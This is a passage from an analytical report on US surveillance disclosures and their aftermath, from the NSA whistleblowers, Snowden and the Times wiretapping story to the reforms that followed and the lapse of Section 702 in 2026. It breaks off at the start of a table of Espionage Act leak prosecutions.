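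The threat of resignations restrained the program more than any outside overseer had. But the NSA kept intercepting calls without warrants, and the public knew nothing about the dispute. On the FISA court, only the presiding judge knew of the program. Officials briefed members of Congress or their staff 17 times before the *Times* story, and Hayden said nobody at the briefings suggested stopping. The White House counsel recalled that congressional leaders had agreed at a March 2004 meeting that the program should continue, but three of the Democrats who attended denied it.

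### What happened to the objectors

William Binney, an NSA mathematician, and his colleague Edward Loomis built a cheap system called ThinThread for analyzing intercepted communications. It concealed Americans' identities until the agency had enough evidence for a warrant. The NSA instead chose Trailblazer, a much larger system from contractors, which it abandoned in 2006. Binney left the agency in October 2001, and in 2002 he and two former colleagues, Loomis and J. Kirk Wiebe, complained about Trailblazer to the Pentagon's inspector general. Thomas Drake, a senior official who had stayed at the NSA, gave the investigators documents. The inspector general's report found that the agency had wasted money and "disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs", according to Type Investigations' *Obama's Crackdown on Whistleblowers* (2013).

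In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of all four men while looking for the *Times*'s sources. Prosecutors suspected that Drake had given secrets to a reporter but never charged him with that (FAS, 2011). They indicted him in 2010 on ten felony counts, including keeping classified material in violation of the Espionage Act. A judge then ruled that Drake could not defend himself unless the government revealed details of an NSA telecommunications technology. The government instead withdrew the evidence behind several main charges (The Nation, *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses*).

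Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer, and received a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. The prosecutor also wanted a $50,000 fine to deter others. Judge Richard Bennett refused and called the case "four years of hell" (Aftergood 2011, *Handling of Drake Leak Case was "Unconscionable," Court Said*).

Drake says the complaint was mainly about waste, so it did not test whether the authorized channels could have stopped the surveillance, although people often cite these men as proof that those channels could not. Type Investigations relies heavily on the four men's account, and the NSA declined to comment. The case does show that employees could use an authorized channel, win most of the argument, and still lose their security clearances and their careers in intelligence. In March 2013 the Pentagon's inspector general rejected Binney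 and Wiebe's request for an investigation into reprisals, partly because the events were more than a decade old.

Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who prepared applications to the FISA court, objected to the surveillance itself. He noticed information in terrorism cases that had not come from any warrant, and suspected that the department was using it to justify new warrants without telling the court where it came from. According to Boghani (2016), in *Whistleblower Facing Ethics Charges Over NSA Leak*, he raised the matter with his superiors without success. He then asked a Senate staffer whether Congress knew. She said she couldn't tell him anything, and warned him that whistleblowers often "don't end up very well".

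In 2004 Tamm called the *Times* from a pay phone. Eighteen FBI agents searched his house in 2007, but the Justice Department decided not to prosecute him. Attorney General Eric Holder would not tell the Senate why, as Ramonas reported in *Holder* (2011). The lawyers' disciplinary office in Washington, D.C., pursued Tamm for revealing his client's secrets and for not reporting the matter higher up in the department. Ashcroft, who then headed the department, had already approved the program. Tamm eventually accepted a public censure, according to the ABA Journal's *Former Justice Department lawyer is censured for telling journalist about wiretap program*. His wish for the government to comply with the law was one mitigating factor.

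### Why the *Times* waited

The *Times* reporters James Risen and Eric Lichtblau had a draft of the wiretapping story in the fall of 2004, but the paper did not publish the story until December 16, 2005. Risen described the delay in *The Intercept* (2018). He had fought his editors over it, but his account includes their explanations.

Risen had read the story's opening paragraphs to Hayden over the phone. Hayden gasped and defended the program as legal and effective, then called the paper's Washington bureau chief, Philip Taubman, and asked him not to run the story. Executive editor Bill Keller met the reporters shortly before the 2004 presidential election. When Risen warned that a source might take the story elsewhere, Keller began to suspect a political motive. He refused to publish before the vote.

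The reporters tried again that December. By then Hayden had invited Taubman to NSA headquarters to meet the people running the program, on condition that he not share what he learned. Keller told Risen that when an official gives that kind of access and warns that people could die, "you take them seriously". Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called Taubman to oppose publication. Taubman killed the story. The editors could not repeat what officials had told them, so the reporters could not correct it.

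Officials had falsely assured the editors that, without a warrant, the agency collected only calling logs and email addresses and never listened to calls or read emails. Risen and Lichtblau eventually persuaded the editors that this was wrong, and Keller says this began to change his mind. Lichtblau also learned that some officials feared prosecution.

Risen had meanwhile put the story in a book due out in January 2006, so it was about to become public anyway. Bush invited the *Times*'s publisher and editors to the Oval Office and warned them that they would have blood on their hands. A few days later, Lichtblau heard that the White House had considered seeking an injunction like the one Nixon sought over the Pentagon Papers. The *Times* put the story online that evening.

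Keller still defends both decisions, and three years after September 11 an editor had reason to take such warnings seriously. But officials had told him that the program was the crown jewel of counterterrorism, a claim editors had no way to check. The inspectors general later found that the NSA's information had value in some FBI investigations but generally played "a limited role" in the bureau's counterterrorism work. The CIA had no procedure for measuring whether the program helped. By waiting until after the election, the editors also kept voters from learning that one of the candidates had authorized the program.

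Bush confirmed the wiretapping the next day, but only that part of the program. In January 2007 the FISA court took over supervision of it, and in 2008 Congress authorized even broader interception of international communications. Taubman later said he would have decided differently if he had known how much more surveillance there was. He learned that from the leaks by Snowden, who had avoided the *Times* because it had delayed publishing the wiretapping story.

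### What Mark Klein saw at AT&T

Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, read the *Times* story and realized he had seen some of the equipment. In January 2006 he walked into the San Francisco office of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a group that defends civil liberties online. The lawyer Cindy Cohn recalls the visit in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'*.

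Klein had maintained the connections between AT&T's network and the rest of the internet in a building on Folsom Street. Fiber-optic cables from the seventh floor ran down to a cabinet on the sixth, where a splitter divided the light into two identical streams. One continued to its destination, and the other went into Room 641A, which only people with NSA clearances could enter. The agency could receive a copy of everything on those cables without slowing the traffic. Klein had more than a hundred pages of AT&T diagrams and tables, according to EFF. AT&T threatened to sue him but never did.

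Klein's documents established what went into the room, but he had no clearance and could not know what the NSA kept or read. Cohn calls the operation "mass, untargeted spying", but a filter that discarded almost everything would have needed the same wiring. Still, the *Times*'s sources had described a program, and Klein added physical details that other engineers could assess. EFF used those details to sue AT&T. Congress then gave telephone companies immunity, which ended the case, so in 2008 EFF sued the NSA instead in *Jewel v. NSA*.

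### Snowden's documents

Snowden was 29, and his job as a systems administrator gave him access to far more material than most people with his clearance had. He had worked for the CIA and then for two contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii. In December 2012 he wrote anonymously to Glenn Greenwald, a columnist at the *Guardian*. He later reached the filmmaker Laura Poitras, who brought in Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post*. In June 2013 he met Greenwald, Poitras and another *Guardian* reporter in Hong Kong. He asked the journalists to decide what the public needed to know, and within days he let them name him.

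Prosecutors charged Snowden with theft and with offenses under sections 793(d) and 798. He flew to Moscow while trying to reach Latin America, and Russia gave him asylum and, in 2022, citizenship. How much he took has not been publicly settled. In 2014 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said Snowden seemed to have taken less than officials first thought. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee put the total at about 1.5 million documents. The NSA's director estimated that reporters had received up to 200,000.

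On June 5 the *Guardian* published a FISA court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA, every day, records of all its customers' calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. It argued that everyone's records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. The FISA court had secretly accepted this argument in 2006, when it began authorizing the telephone records part of Bush's program.

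In May 2006, *USA Today* reported that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records. The government did not confirm the report. Two of the companies it named denied having contracts to supply the records, and the paper later said it could not establish that they did. Seven years later, the *Guardian* was able to publish a court order for phone records, signed by a judge, and Clapper acknowledged the order within a day.

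The next day the *Post* and the *Guardian* revealed PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from nine companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple. Both papers reported that the agency had direct access to company servers. The companies denied it, and later official descriptions supported them. The government sent a company a "selector", such as an email address it believed a foreigner abroad was using, and the company had to hand over the account's communications. The leaked slides were genuine, but the reporters had read too much into a phrase on one of them. PRISM operated under the 2008 statute, so the legal power was public, but the program's scale and the companies involved were secret.

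Editors consulted officials but did not let them control the timing. The *Guardian* gave the government a few hours' notice of the Verizon story. Gellman reported that Snowden had wanted the *Post* to publish all 41 PRISM slides within 72 hours. The *Post* would not promise that, discussed the slides with officials, and at first printed four. Alan Rusbridger, the *Guardian*'s editor, told a British parliamentary committee in December 2013 that his paper had published about 1 percent of the Snowden files it held and had consulted officials more than 100 times.

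This kind of selection has limits once several newsrooms hold the same files. In March 2014 the *Post* described a system that recorded every call in a foreign country, but agreed not to name the country. In May *The Intercept*, which Greenwald and Poitras had helped found, named the Bahamas as one of the places where the NSA did this. It withheld the name of a second country because it feared violence there. Days later WikiLeaks said the second country was Afghanistan.

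### "Not wittingly"

On March 12, 2013, twelve weeks before the Verizon story, Senator Ron Wyden asked Clapper at a public hearing whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and when asked again said, "Not wittingly." Wyden sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and knew the answer was false. His staff had sent Clapper's office the question the day before, and afterward they gave Clapper a chance to correct his answer, but he did not change it.

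After the leak, Clapper told NBC that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He later wrote to the committee that he had been thinking of the interception of calls and messages and had not thought of section 215. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because if he wasn't thinking of the program, he couldn't have been choosing the least untruthful way to deny it. Prosecutors never charged him. An honest answer would have revealed a classified program, but he could have declined to discuss the matter in public.

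Snowden said the testimony was his breaking point. It may have strengthened his resolve, but the House committee pointed out that his mass downloading had begun eight months earlier, and he had already written to Greenwald.

### Proving that the NSA was watching

A person who sues in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused, a requirement called standing. In a lawsuit over secret surveillance, that usually means proving that the government collected the plaintiff's own communications. In 2006 a judge in Detroit ruled Bush's wiretapping unconstitutional. An appeals court threw out the case the next year because the lawyers and journalists who had sued could not prove the NSA had intercepted their communications.

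*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* also failed for lack of standing. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged the 2008 law, saying it let the NSA intercept their calls with contacts abroad. On February 26, 2013, the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that their fear was speculative because the government would have to target their contacts, choose this law to do so, win the FISA court's approval, succeed in intercepting them, and pick up the plaintiffs' own words. The plaintiffs had also spent money on travel to avoid using the telephone, but he held that they could not create standing by paying to avoid a harm that was not "certainly impending".

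Alito answered the objection that no one could ever sue by noting that the government had to notify criminal defendants when it used such evidence against them. The government's lawyer had told the Court the same, but prosecutors had not been notifying defendants when evidence came indirectly from this surveillance. The Justice Department changed its practice later in 2013, after the Snowden disclosures drew attention to the program.

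The ACLU sued over the telephone records six days after the *Guardian* published the Verizon order. The ACLU was a customer of the subsidiary named in the order, so it knew its own records were covered. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the ACLU had standing and that section 215 did not authorize the program. The judges said the government's reading of "relevant" had no real limit. They did not decide whether the program was constitutional, and they let it continue while Congress debated a replacement.

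Clapper had also confirmed that the order was genuine, so the case doesn't show that a leaked document is enough by itself. The published order also named only one Verizon company. Larry Klayman, a conservative lawyer, sued over the same program and won an injunction, but an appeals court in Washington set it aside in August 2015 because he used a different Verizon company, Verizon Wireless.

Plaintiffs challenging the NSA's access to internet cables fared worse, despite Klein's diagrams and Snowden's slides. In the *Jewel* case, an appeals panel found too little evidence that the government had interfered with the plaintiffs' own communications, Courthouse News reported. The Ninth Circuit (2021) therefore did not consider whether the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of court, also barred the case. The Supreme Court refused to hear it, as the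 Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes in *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2022). Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, persuaded an appeals court that it had evidence of standing but lost because of that privilege. Its case ended in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Wikimedia Denied Certiorari Over State Secrets Privilege In NSA Surveillance Suit* (2023).

The leak also helped a criminal defendant learn how the government had found him. A jury had convicted Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, and three other men of sending or conspiring to send $10,900 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. After Snowden's disclosures, an FBI official told Congress that the telephone records program had led agents to reopen an investigation of Moalin, and Moalin asked for a new trial. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), a federal appeals court in California held that the program had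 violated FISA and may well have been unconstitutional, but it upheld the convictions because the records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges, who had read the classified file, wrote that it was inconsistent with any public impression that the program had been important to the case.

### What the telephone program achieved

Officials had presented Moalin's case as a success for the program. In the first weeks after the leak, they said NSA surveillance had helped stop more than 50 terrorist plots. At a Senate hearing that October, the NSA's director conceded that the telephone records had been critical in only one or perhaps two cases.

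The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could see classified files, examined the program in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had "made a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the program had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, Moalin. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Its members split three to two over whether the program was legal. The dissenters also argued that the records could help show that a foreign plot had no American participants.

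In July the same board judged PRISM, and the NSA's collection from internet cables under the same law, more favorably. It found that this surveillance had helped the government discover and disrupt plots, and that its core was lawful, though it wanted more protection for Americans whose messages the agency collected. The board's criticism of the telephone program is more convincing because it defended this surveillance. Its findings also mean that the public value of Snowden's leak varies greatly from one document to another.

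### What the leak cost

In a unanimous, bipartisan report in September 2016, the House Intelligence Committee said Snowden had caused "tremendous damage". It said most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and concerned military and intelligence programs of great interest to rivals. The committee expected the government to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and eventually billions, to repair the damage.

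The committee did not interview Snowden or people who might testify at his trial, and it censored most of its specific examples of damage. Gellman found errors in its account of Snowden's life, including his education and discharge from the Army. Those errors make the committee's description of Snowden less reliable but have little bearing on its classified evidence about lost intelligence.

Some of the harm is public. Brazil's president postponed a state visit to Washington over NSA spying on her communications, and reports that the agency had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone damaged relations with Germany. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that thousands of companies used to move personal data to the United States, in a case that began with the PRISM story. In January 2014 the *New York Times* published a badly redacted slide that exposed an NSA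 employee's name and a target in Iraq. Google also sped up its encryption of traffic between data centers, which deprived the NSA of intelligence but also protected Google's customers from other eavesdroppers.

There is less public evidence that terrorists escaped surveillance because of the leak. Officials said repeatedly that al-Qaeda and others had changed how they communicated. A 2014 study by Flashpoint, a security firm, found little change in jihadists' use of encryption, which they had adopted years before. But the study covered only what they discussed or distributed online, so it would have missed a target who quietly stopped using a telephone.

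No public evidence supports the claim that Snowden gave his files to Russia or China, and officials have not publicly linked any death to the leak. The House committee said he had been in contact with Russian intelligence since arriving in Moscow, but it redacted the supporting material. Snowden denies cooperating and says he took no documents to Russia. Even if that's true, foreign services could have stolen copies from journalists. The government would classify its evidence of lost sources or methods, so the public record probably understates the damage, and outsiders cannot estimate by how much.

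### Could Snowden have complained instead?

The House committee argued that Snowden could have brought his concerns to it and that the law would have protected him. Snowden says he raised them with more than ten colleagues and supervisors. The NSA found one relevant email from him to its lawyers, sent in April 2013. In it he asked whether an executive order could override a statute, but he did not complain about any program. By then he had been in touch with journalists for months, so he did not go to the press only after trying formal channels.

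Official channels would probably have failed on the telephone records. More than a dozen FISA court judges had approved the program, so it would have been hard to present as the serious violation of law that an "urgent concern" requires. George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general at the time, said in 2014 that his office could have explained to Snowden what he had misunderstood. A complaint to the intelligence committees would have told them nothing new, because they already knew about the program. Two members, Wyden and Mark Udall, had warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned by how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, but neither said what the interpretation was.

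The protection against reprisal was also weaker than the committee suggested. Obama's 2012 directive did not clearly cover contractors, and Congress did not specifically protect them until 2018. An employee in Snowden's position could reasonably have expected to lose his clearance without changing anything.

The argument that a complaint would have failed defends the leak of the Verizon order much better than the rest of what Snowden took. A complaint about spying on a foreign army would also have failed, but mainly because such spying is lawful and Congress pays the NSA to do it. Snowden could have given reporters the court order and the documents on Americans' communications and left the military files where they were. Ellsberg had held back four volumes himself, whereas Snowden let journalists make most of the decisions about what to withhold, and they then had to protect a large collection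 of secrets they never meant to publish.

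## Reforms that followed disclosures, and how long they lasted

Most of the big disclosures since 1971 led to some reform, usually within five years. Congress, for example, banned the bulk collection of Americans' phone records two years after Snowden exposed it. But some reforms lasted much longer than others. Attorneys general rewrote guidelines that no statute protected. A 1978 surveillance law remained in force even though a president bypassed it for years. In 2008 Congress authorized much of the wiretapping that the press had exposed, and that authority expired in June 2026 because the House could not agree on how to renew it.

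### The burglary in Media, Pennsylvania

On March 8, 1971, a group of antiwar activists, whom the FBI never caught, broke into the bureau's small office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took its files. Their leader, the physicist William Davidon, suspected that the FBI was suppressing dissent and thought no official would investigate its director, J. Edgar Hoover. Betty Medsger, one of the reporters who received the files, told PBS News Hour that their publication led to the first calls in Congress for an investigation of the FBI.

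One of the stolen papers was a routing slip marked COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". Since 1956 the FBI had been secretly working to "disrupt" and "neutralize" domestic groups, from the Communist Party and the Ku Klux Klan to Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference. The Senate's Church Committee later investigated the intelligence agencies, and its staff study *COINTELPRO* (1976) counted 2,370 approved actions. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and falsely labeled members of violent groups as police informers. They had the tax authorities audit a professor to distract him from politics.

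The FBI ended COINTELPRO on April 27, 1971, seven weeks after the burglary of its office in Media, Pennsylvania, "for security reasons". No reporter had yet worked out what "COINTELPRO" meant. According to Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, Carl Stern of NBC noticed the word on a stolen FBI slip in March 1972. Stern had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get the records. The order ending the program still allowed similar actions in "exceptional circumstances", and Senate investigators found three. Fear of exposure therefore stopped the formal program quickly, but any rule against starting another took years.

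### Hersh and the Church Committee

*Huge C.I.A. Operation Reported in U.S. Against Antiwar Forces*, by Seymour Hersh, led the front page of the *New York Times* on December 22, 1974. Citing government sources, Hersh (1974) wrote that the CIA had violated its charter by spying on the antiwar movement and had kept files on at least 10,000 Americans. President Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to investigate. The Rockefeller Commission confirmed the operation but found files on fewer citizens than Hersh had reported. It counted about 13,000 files, 7,200 of them on American citizens, and found an index of more than 300,000 names.

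By then the CIA had ended the program Hersh exposed. In May 1973 the agency's director, James Schlesinger, learned that the CIA had helped two of its former officers who were involved in the Watergate burglary. He ordered his staff to report anything the agency had done that might be illegal, according to the National Security Archive. Their answers, known as the "family jewels", ran to 694 pages and led the agency to end or limit several programs, including this one.

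The story had more effect on Congress. The Rockefeller Commission noted that the Senate had rejected proposals for a CIA oversight committee in 1956 and, by 61 votes to 28, in 1966. Five weeks after Hersh's article, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate the intelligence agencies. Senator Frank Church's committee interviewed some 800 witnesses, went through 110,000 documents, and made 96 recommendations in April 1976, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*.

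The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Congress limited future FBI directors to a single ten-year term because J. Edgar Hoover had run the bureau for 48 years. In 1978 it passed FISA, which requires court orders for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. Attorney General Edward Levi wrote guidelines on what facts the FBI needed before investigating a political group.

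Levi's guidelines were the easiest to change, because a later attorney general could issue new ones, as three did in 1983, 2002 and 2008. Under the 2008 version, agents could open an "assessment" of a person or group without any particular facts suggesting a crime. President Carter's 1978 executive order on intelligence lasted three years before President Reagan replaced it.

The committees are still at work after about 50 years. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommends a bill to authorize another year of spending by the agencies. FISA's basic rule is also still law. But President Bush ignored that rule starting in 2001, and the committee members who knew about his program did not stop it, so the committees failed at the task Congress created them for.

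### The wiretapping story leads to a broader law

After the *Times* exposed Bush's program in December 2005, Democrats won both houses of Congress in 2006. The new majority let the surveillance continue. It passed a temporary law in August 2007 that expanded the government's powers, and in July 2008 it passed the FISA Amendments Act.

Section 702 of that act let the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. Instead, the FISA court reviewed the general procedures for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collected, and could approve them for up to a year at a time. PRISM, which Snowden revealed in 2013, operated under this section. The government also collected the communications of Americans who wrote to or called a foreign target, and FBI agents could search them without a warrant. A court opinion released in 2023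 showed that the FBI had misused these searches more than 278,000 times in 2020 and early 2021.

The law added some protections. The government now needed a court order to target an American abroad, whereas before, the attorney general's approval had been enough. Congress also ordered the inspectors general to produce the report that documented Bush's program. And Section 702 had an expiry date, so the government would have to ask Congress to renew it. But the leak of the wiretapping story did not end warrantless surveillance.

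### Abu Ghraib and the secret prisons

In January 2004 Joseph Darby, an Army specialist at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, gave Army investigators a disc of photographs showing American soldiers abusing prisoners. The Army began a criminal investigation, so this authorized channel worked. The public learned very little until CBS broadcast some of the photographs on April 28. The network had waited two weeks at the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and went ahead when it learned other journalists had the story.

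On November 2, 2005, Dana Priest reported in the *Washington Post* that the CIA was holding terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad. The paper withheld the names of the Eastern European countries involved because officials asked it to. Eight weeks later President Bush signed the Detainee Treatment Act, which forbade cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody.

Priest's story can't have started that reform, because the Senate had approved the ban by 90 to 9 on October 5, four weeks before the story appeared. The sponsor, John McCain, whom the North Vietnamese had tortured as a prisoner of war, was responding mainly to the abuse of prisoners in military custody. Her reporting may have helped later, when Vice President Dick Cheney was asking Congress to exempt the CIA. Readers now knew what the exemption would cover, and Congress refused it.

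The act restricted military interrogators, but not the CIA's, to the methods in the Army's field manual. In secret opinions, Justice Department lawyers had already concluded that waterboarding and the agency's other methods were not cruel, inhuman or degrading. The leak also prompted a cover-up of a kind, as CIA officials destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations a week after Priest's story.

Much of the remaining reform came from a court ruling and an election. In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to al-Qaeda prisoners, and ten weeks later Bush acknowledged the CIA prisons and moved 14 prisoners from them to Guantánamo Bay. In 2008 he vetoed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army manual. Barack Obama imposed that limit by executive order in January 2009, two days after taking office, and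 told the CIA to close its prisons.

Congress made the interrogation limit law in November 2015, ten years after Priest's article. By then the Senate Intelligence Committee had published the summary of a long study, which found that the CIA's methods were more brutal than the agency had admitted and had not worked. The committee began investigating after the *Times* reported in 2007 that the CIA had destroyed the tapes. Congress did not include the ban on CIA prisons in the statute. In January 2017 reporters obtained a draft order that would have revoked Obama's order and opened a review of whether to bring the prisons back. President Trump never signed it.

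### The phone records program after Snowden

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 left customers' records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get the FISA court's approval to obtain those connected to a particular number or other search term. The act also required the government to publish important FISA court opinions, at least in summary, and created a panel of outside lawyers who could argue before the court.

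The replacement program was narrower but did not work well. In 2018 the NSA deleted about three years of records because phone companies had sent it some that it had no authority to receive, and it stopped collecting records early the next year. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

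Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which had supplied the legal basis, expired on March 15, 2020. The House and Senate each passed a renewal bill in different versions, but House leaders dropped it because Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, threatened a veto. Congress has not revived the section. Investigators kept a narrower power from before 2001 and could still use Section 215 in investigations that had begun before it expired.

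### Section 702 runs out

Section 702 lasted longer. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 the House split 212 to 212 on an amendment that would have required a warrant to search for Americans' messages, so it failed. The 2024 renewal was for two years, until April 20, 2026.

The administration wanted to renew the FISA surveillance authority for 18 months without changes. On April 17, after a five-year version had failed, about 20 House Republicans joined most Democrats to block the 18-month renewal, PBS (2026) reported. Congress then extended the authority for ten days. The House next passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, with new criminal penalties for abuse and a requirement that the FBI write down its reasons for searches involving Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate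 was unlikely to accept that bill, so both chambers approved a six-week extension instead, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported. On June 11 another House vote failed, and the authority expired at the end of the next day.

Opponents of the program gave different explanations. EPIC (2026) blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires Because Donald Trump Tried To Tie It* (2026) blamed Trump's attempt to link the renewal to a voting bill. EFF gave ironic thanks to Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist whom Trump had chosen to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for renewal collapsed after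 that appointment. These explanations have little to do with Snowden, though his disclosures had helped build support in both parties for the warrant requirement.

The surveillance has continued because the FISA court had approved another year of it in March, and the 2008 law keeps such approvals in force until they expire, in this case on March 17, 2027. After that, the government will generally need an individual order for each target under the original 1978 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). That would severely limit a program that, by the government's account, contributes to more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing (Michigan Public, 2026).

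Democrats won both houses in November's midterm elections, and supporters of Section 702 wanted to act before the new members arrived. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that one Republican senator had proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defense bill. Congress had previously used a defense bill to extend the section by four months. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to move quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". As of late November, Senator Wyden was still holding out for major changes, and Congress had not renewed the law.

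| Disclosure | Reform | Years to reform | Later weakening | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO files, 1971 | Levi guidelines, 1976 | 5 | Looser versions in 1983, 2002 and 2008 | Replaced |
| COINTELPRO files, 1971 | Ten-year limit for FBI directors, 1976 | 5.5 | Presidents dismissed directors early in 1993 and 2017 | In force |
| Hersh on the CIA, 1974 | Intelligence committees, 1976 and 1977 | 1.5 to 2.5 | Members knew of later programs and did not stop them | Active |
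| Hersh on the CIA, 1974 | FISA, 1978 | 4 | Bush bypassed it from 2001; Congress widened it in 2007 and 2008 | Core in force |
| Warrantless wiretapping, 2005 | FISA Amendments Act, 2008 | 2.5 | Improper FBI searches | Surveillance powers expired June 12; existing approvals run to March 2027 |
| Abu Ghraib photographs, 2004 | Detainee Treatment Act, 2005 | 1.5 | Secret legal opinions favorable to the CIA | In force |
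| Secret prisons, 2005 | Obama's executive order, 2009 | 3 | Draft repeal in 2017, never signed | Interrogation limits now also in statute; prison ban is not |
| Secret prisons, 2005 | Interrogation law, 2015 | 10 | None known | In force |
| Snowden, 2013 | USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | 2 | NSA received records it had no right to | Phone program closed; Section 215 expired in 2020 |

### Would the reforms have come anyway?

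Elections, court rulings and wider scandals contributed to nearly every reform in the table, so the leaks may have mattered less than people think. The history of interrogation supports this view, as does the CIA's decision to end its domestic spying because of Watergate. The courts also influenced FISA. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups for security reasons, and it invited Congress to write rules for such surveillance.

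Section 215 is the best evidence that disclosure itself can lead to reform. Congress renewed it in 2011 despite vague public warnings from Senators Wyden and Udall. In July 2013, seven weeks after the *Guardian* published the Verizon order, a proposal to end the phone records program lost in the House by only 12 votes. A change of party control does not explain the shift, because the 2012 election had left Obama in the White House and Republicans in control of the House. In 2015, an appeals court ruled against the program in a lawsuit that depended on the leaked order.

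The timing of the Church investigation also suggests that Hersh's story mattered. Nixon had resigned four months before it appeared, and Stern had already forced the FBI to release COINTELPRO records, but neither event had led the Senate to create an intelligence committee. Democratic gains in the November 1974 elections can't explain the 82 to 4 vote to create one, because they added only a handful of senators. Medsger, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), goes too far when she says that without Stern's work "the reforms would never have happened". By 1975, any of several scandals might have led to hearings.

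The Church Committee concluded that "public airing" was the most effective way to stop or reform abusive programs. It found that the Army had cut back its surveillance of civilians only after press reports, and that the CIA had dropped secret ties with many American student groups and foundations after a similar exposure. It also found exceptions. In 1973 a new tax commissioner abolished a unit that gathered political intelligence, and in the 1960s the CIA suspended drug tests on unwitting people after its own inspector general objected. The committee held televised hearings, so it had reason to favor publicity, but more of the programs it listed ended because of exposure or the threat of it than for other reasons.

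Leaks alone have seldom changed the law. But voters and most legislators can't demand a law about a program they have never heard of, and the few legislators who know about it can't explain in public why one is needed.

### Why some reforms lasted

Statutes have generally outlasted executive orders and guidelines, because repealing a statute takes a public vote. But some orders also last. President Ford banned political assassination by executive order in 1976, and Carter and Reagan kept the ban in their own orders. A president could revoke it alone, but would have to defend doing so. A secret legal opinion carries less political risk, and such opinions weakened both the ban on cruel treatment and FISA more than attempts at repeal did.

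A permanent body helps because its members and staff gain knowledge over time and have a reason to defend the body's powers. Wyden joined the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2001 and is still using what he learned there. But such a body needs members, and in January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum. The board had written the most detailed public assessments of the NSA's programs.

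The reforms that lasted also had support from people with some power. After Snowden, technology companies wanted limits on surveillance because their foreign customers had stopped trusting them. Retired generals backed McCain on interrogation, partly because they feared that enemies would mistreat American prisoners. By contrast, Levi's guidelines mainly protected radical groups, which had few supporters in Congress when attorneys general loosened the rules.

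Expiry dates give opponents of a surveillance power a regular chance to bargain, since the government loses the power if Congress does nothing, but they work badly for protections. When the 2008 law expired in June 2026, so did its rule requiring a court order to target an American abroad. A week earlier, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees had asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have officials draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. The 1978 law would still prohibit wiretapping people inside the United States without a court order, but it also did so in 2001, when Bush's lawyers secretly decided that he could disregard it.

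## Who has been prosecuted for leaking, and with what result

The reforms that followed disclosures did little for the people who made them, and Congress has never let sources argue in court that a leak did more good than harm. For decades few sources needed that defense, because prosecutors rarely charged them. Since 2009, prosecutors have used the Espionage Act against about 20 people accused of disclosing secrets to the press or the public, more than three times as many as in the Act's first 92 years. Most of those convicted pleaded guilty.

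### Counting the cases

The table counts people charged under the Espionage Act in connection with disclosures to the press or the general public, including those whose charges a court or prosecutor later dropped. It follows the rule used in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Press-related prosecutions under the Espionage Act*, a collection of court papers.

| Administration | People charged | Names |
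|---|---|---|
| Nixon | 2 | Daniel Ellsberg, Anthony Russo |
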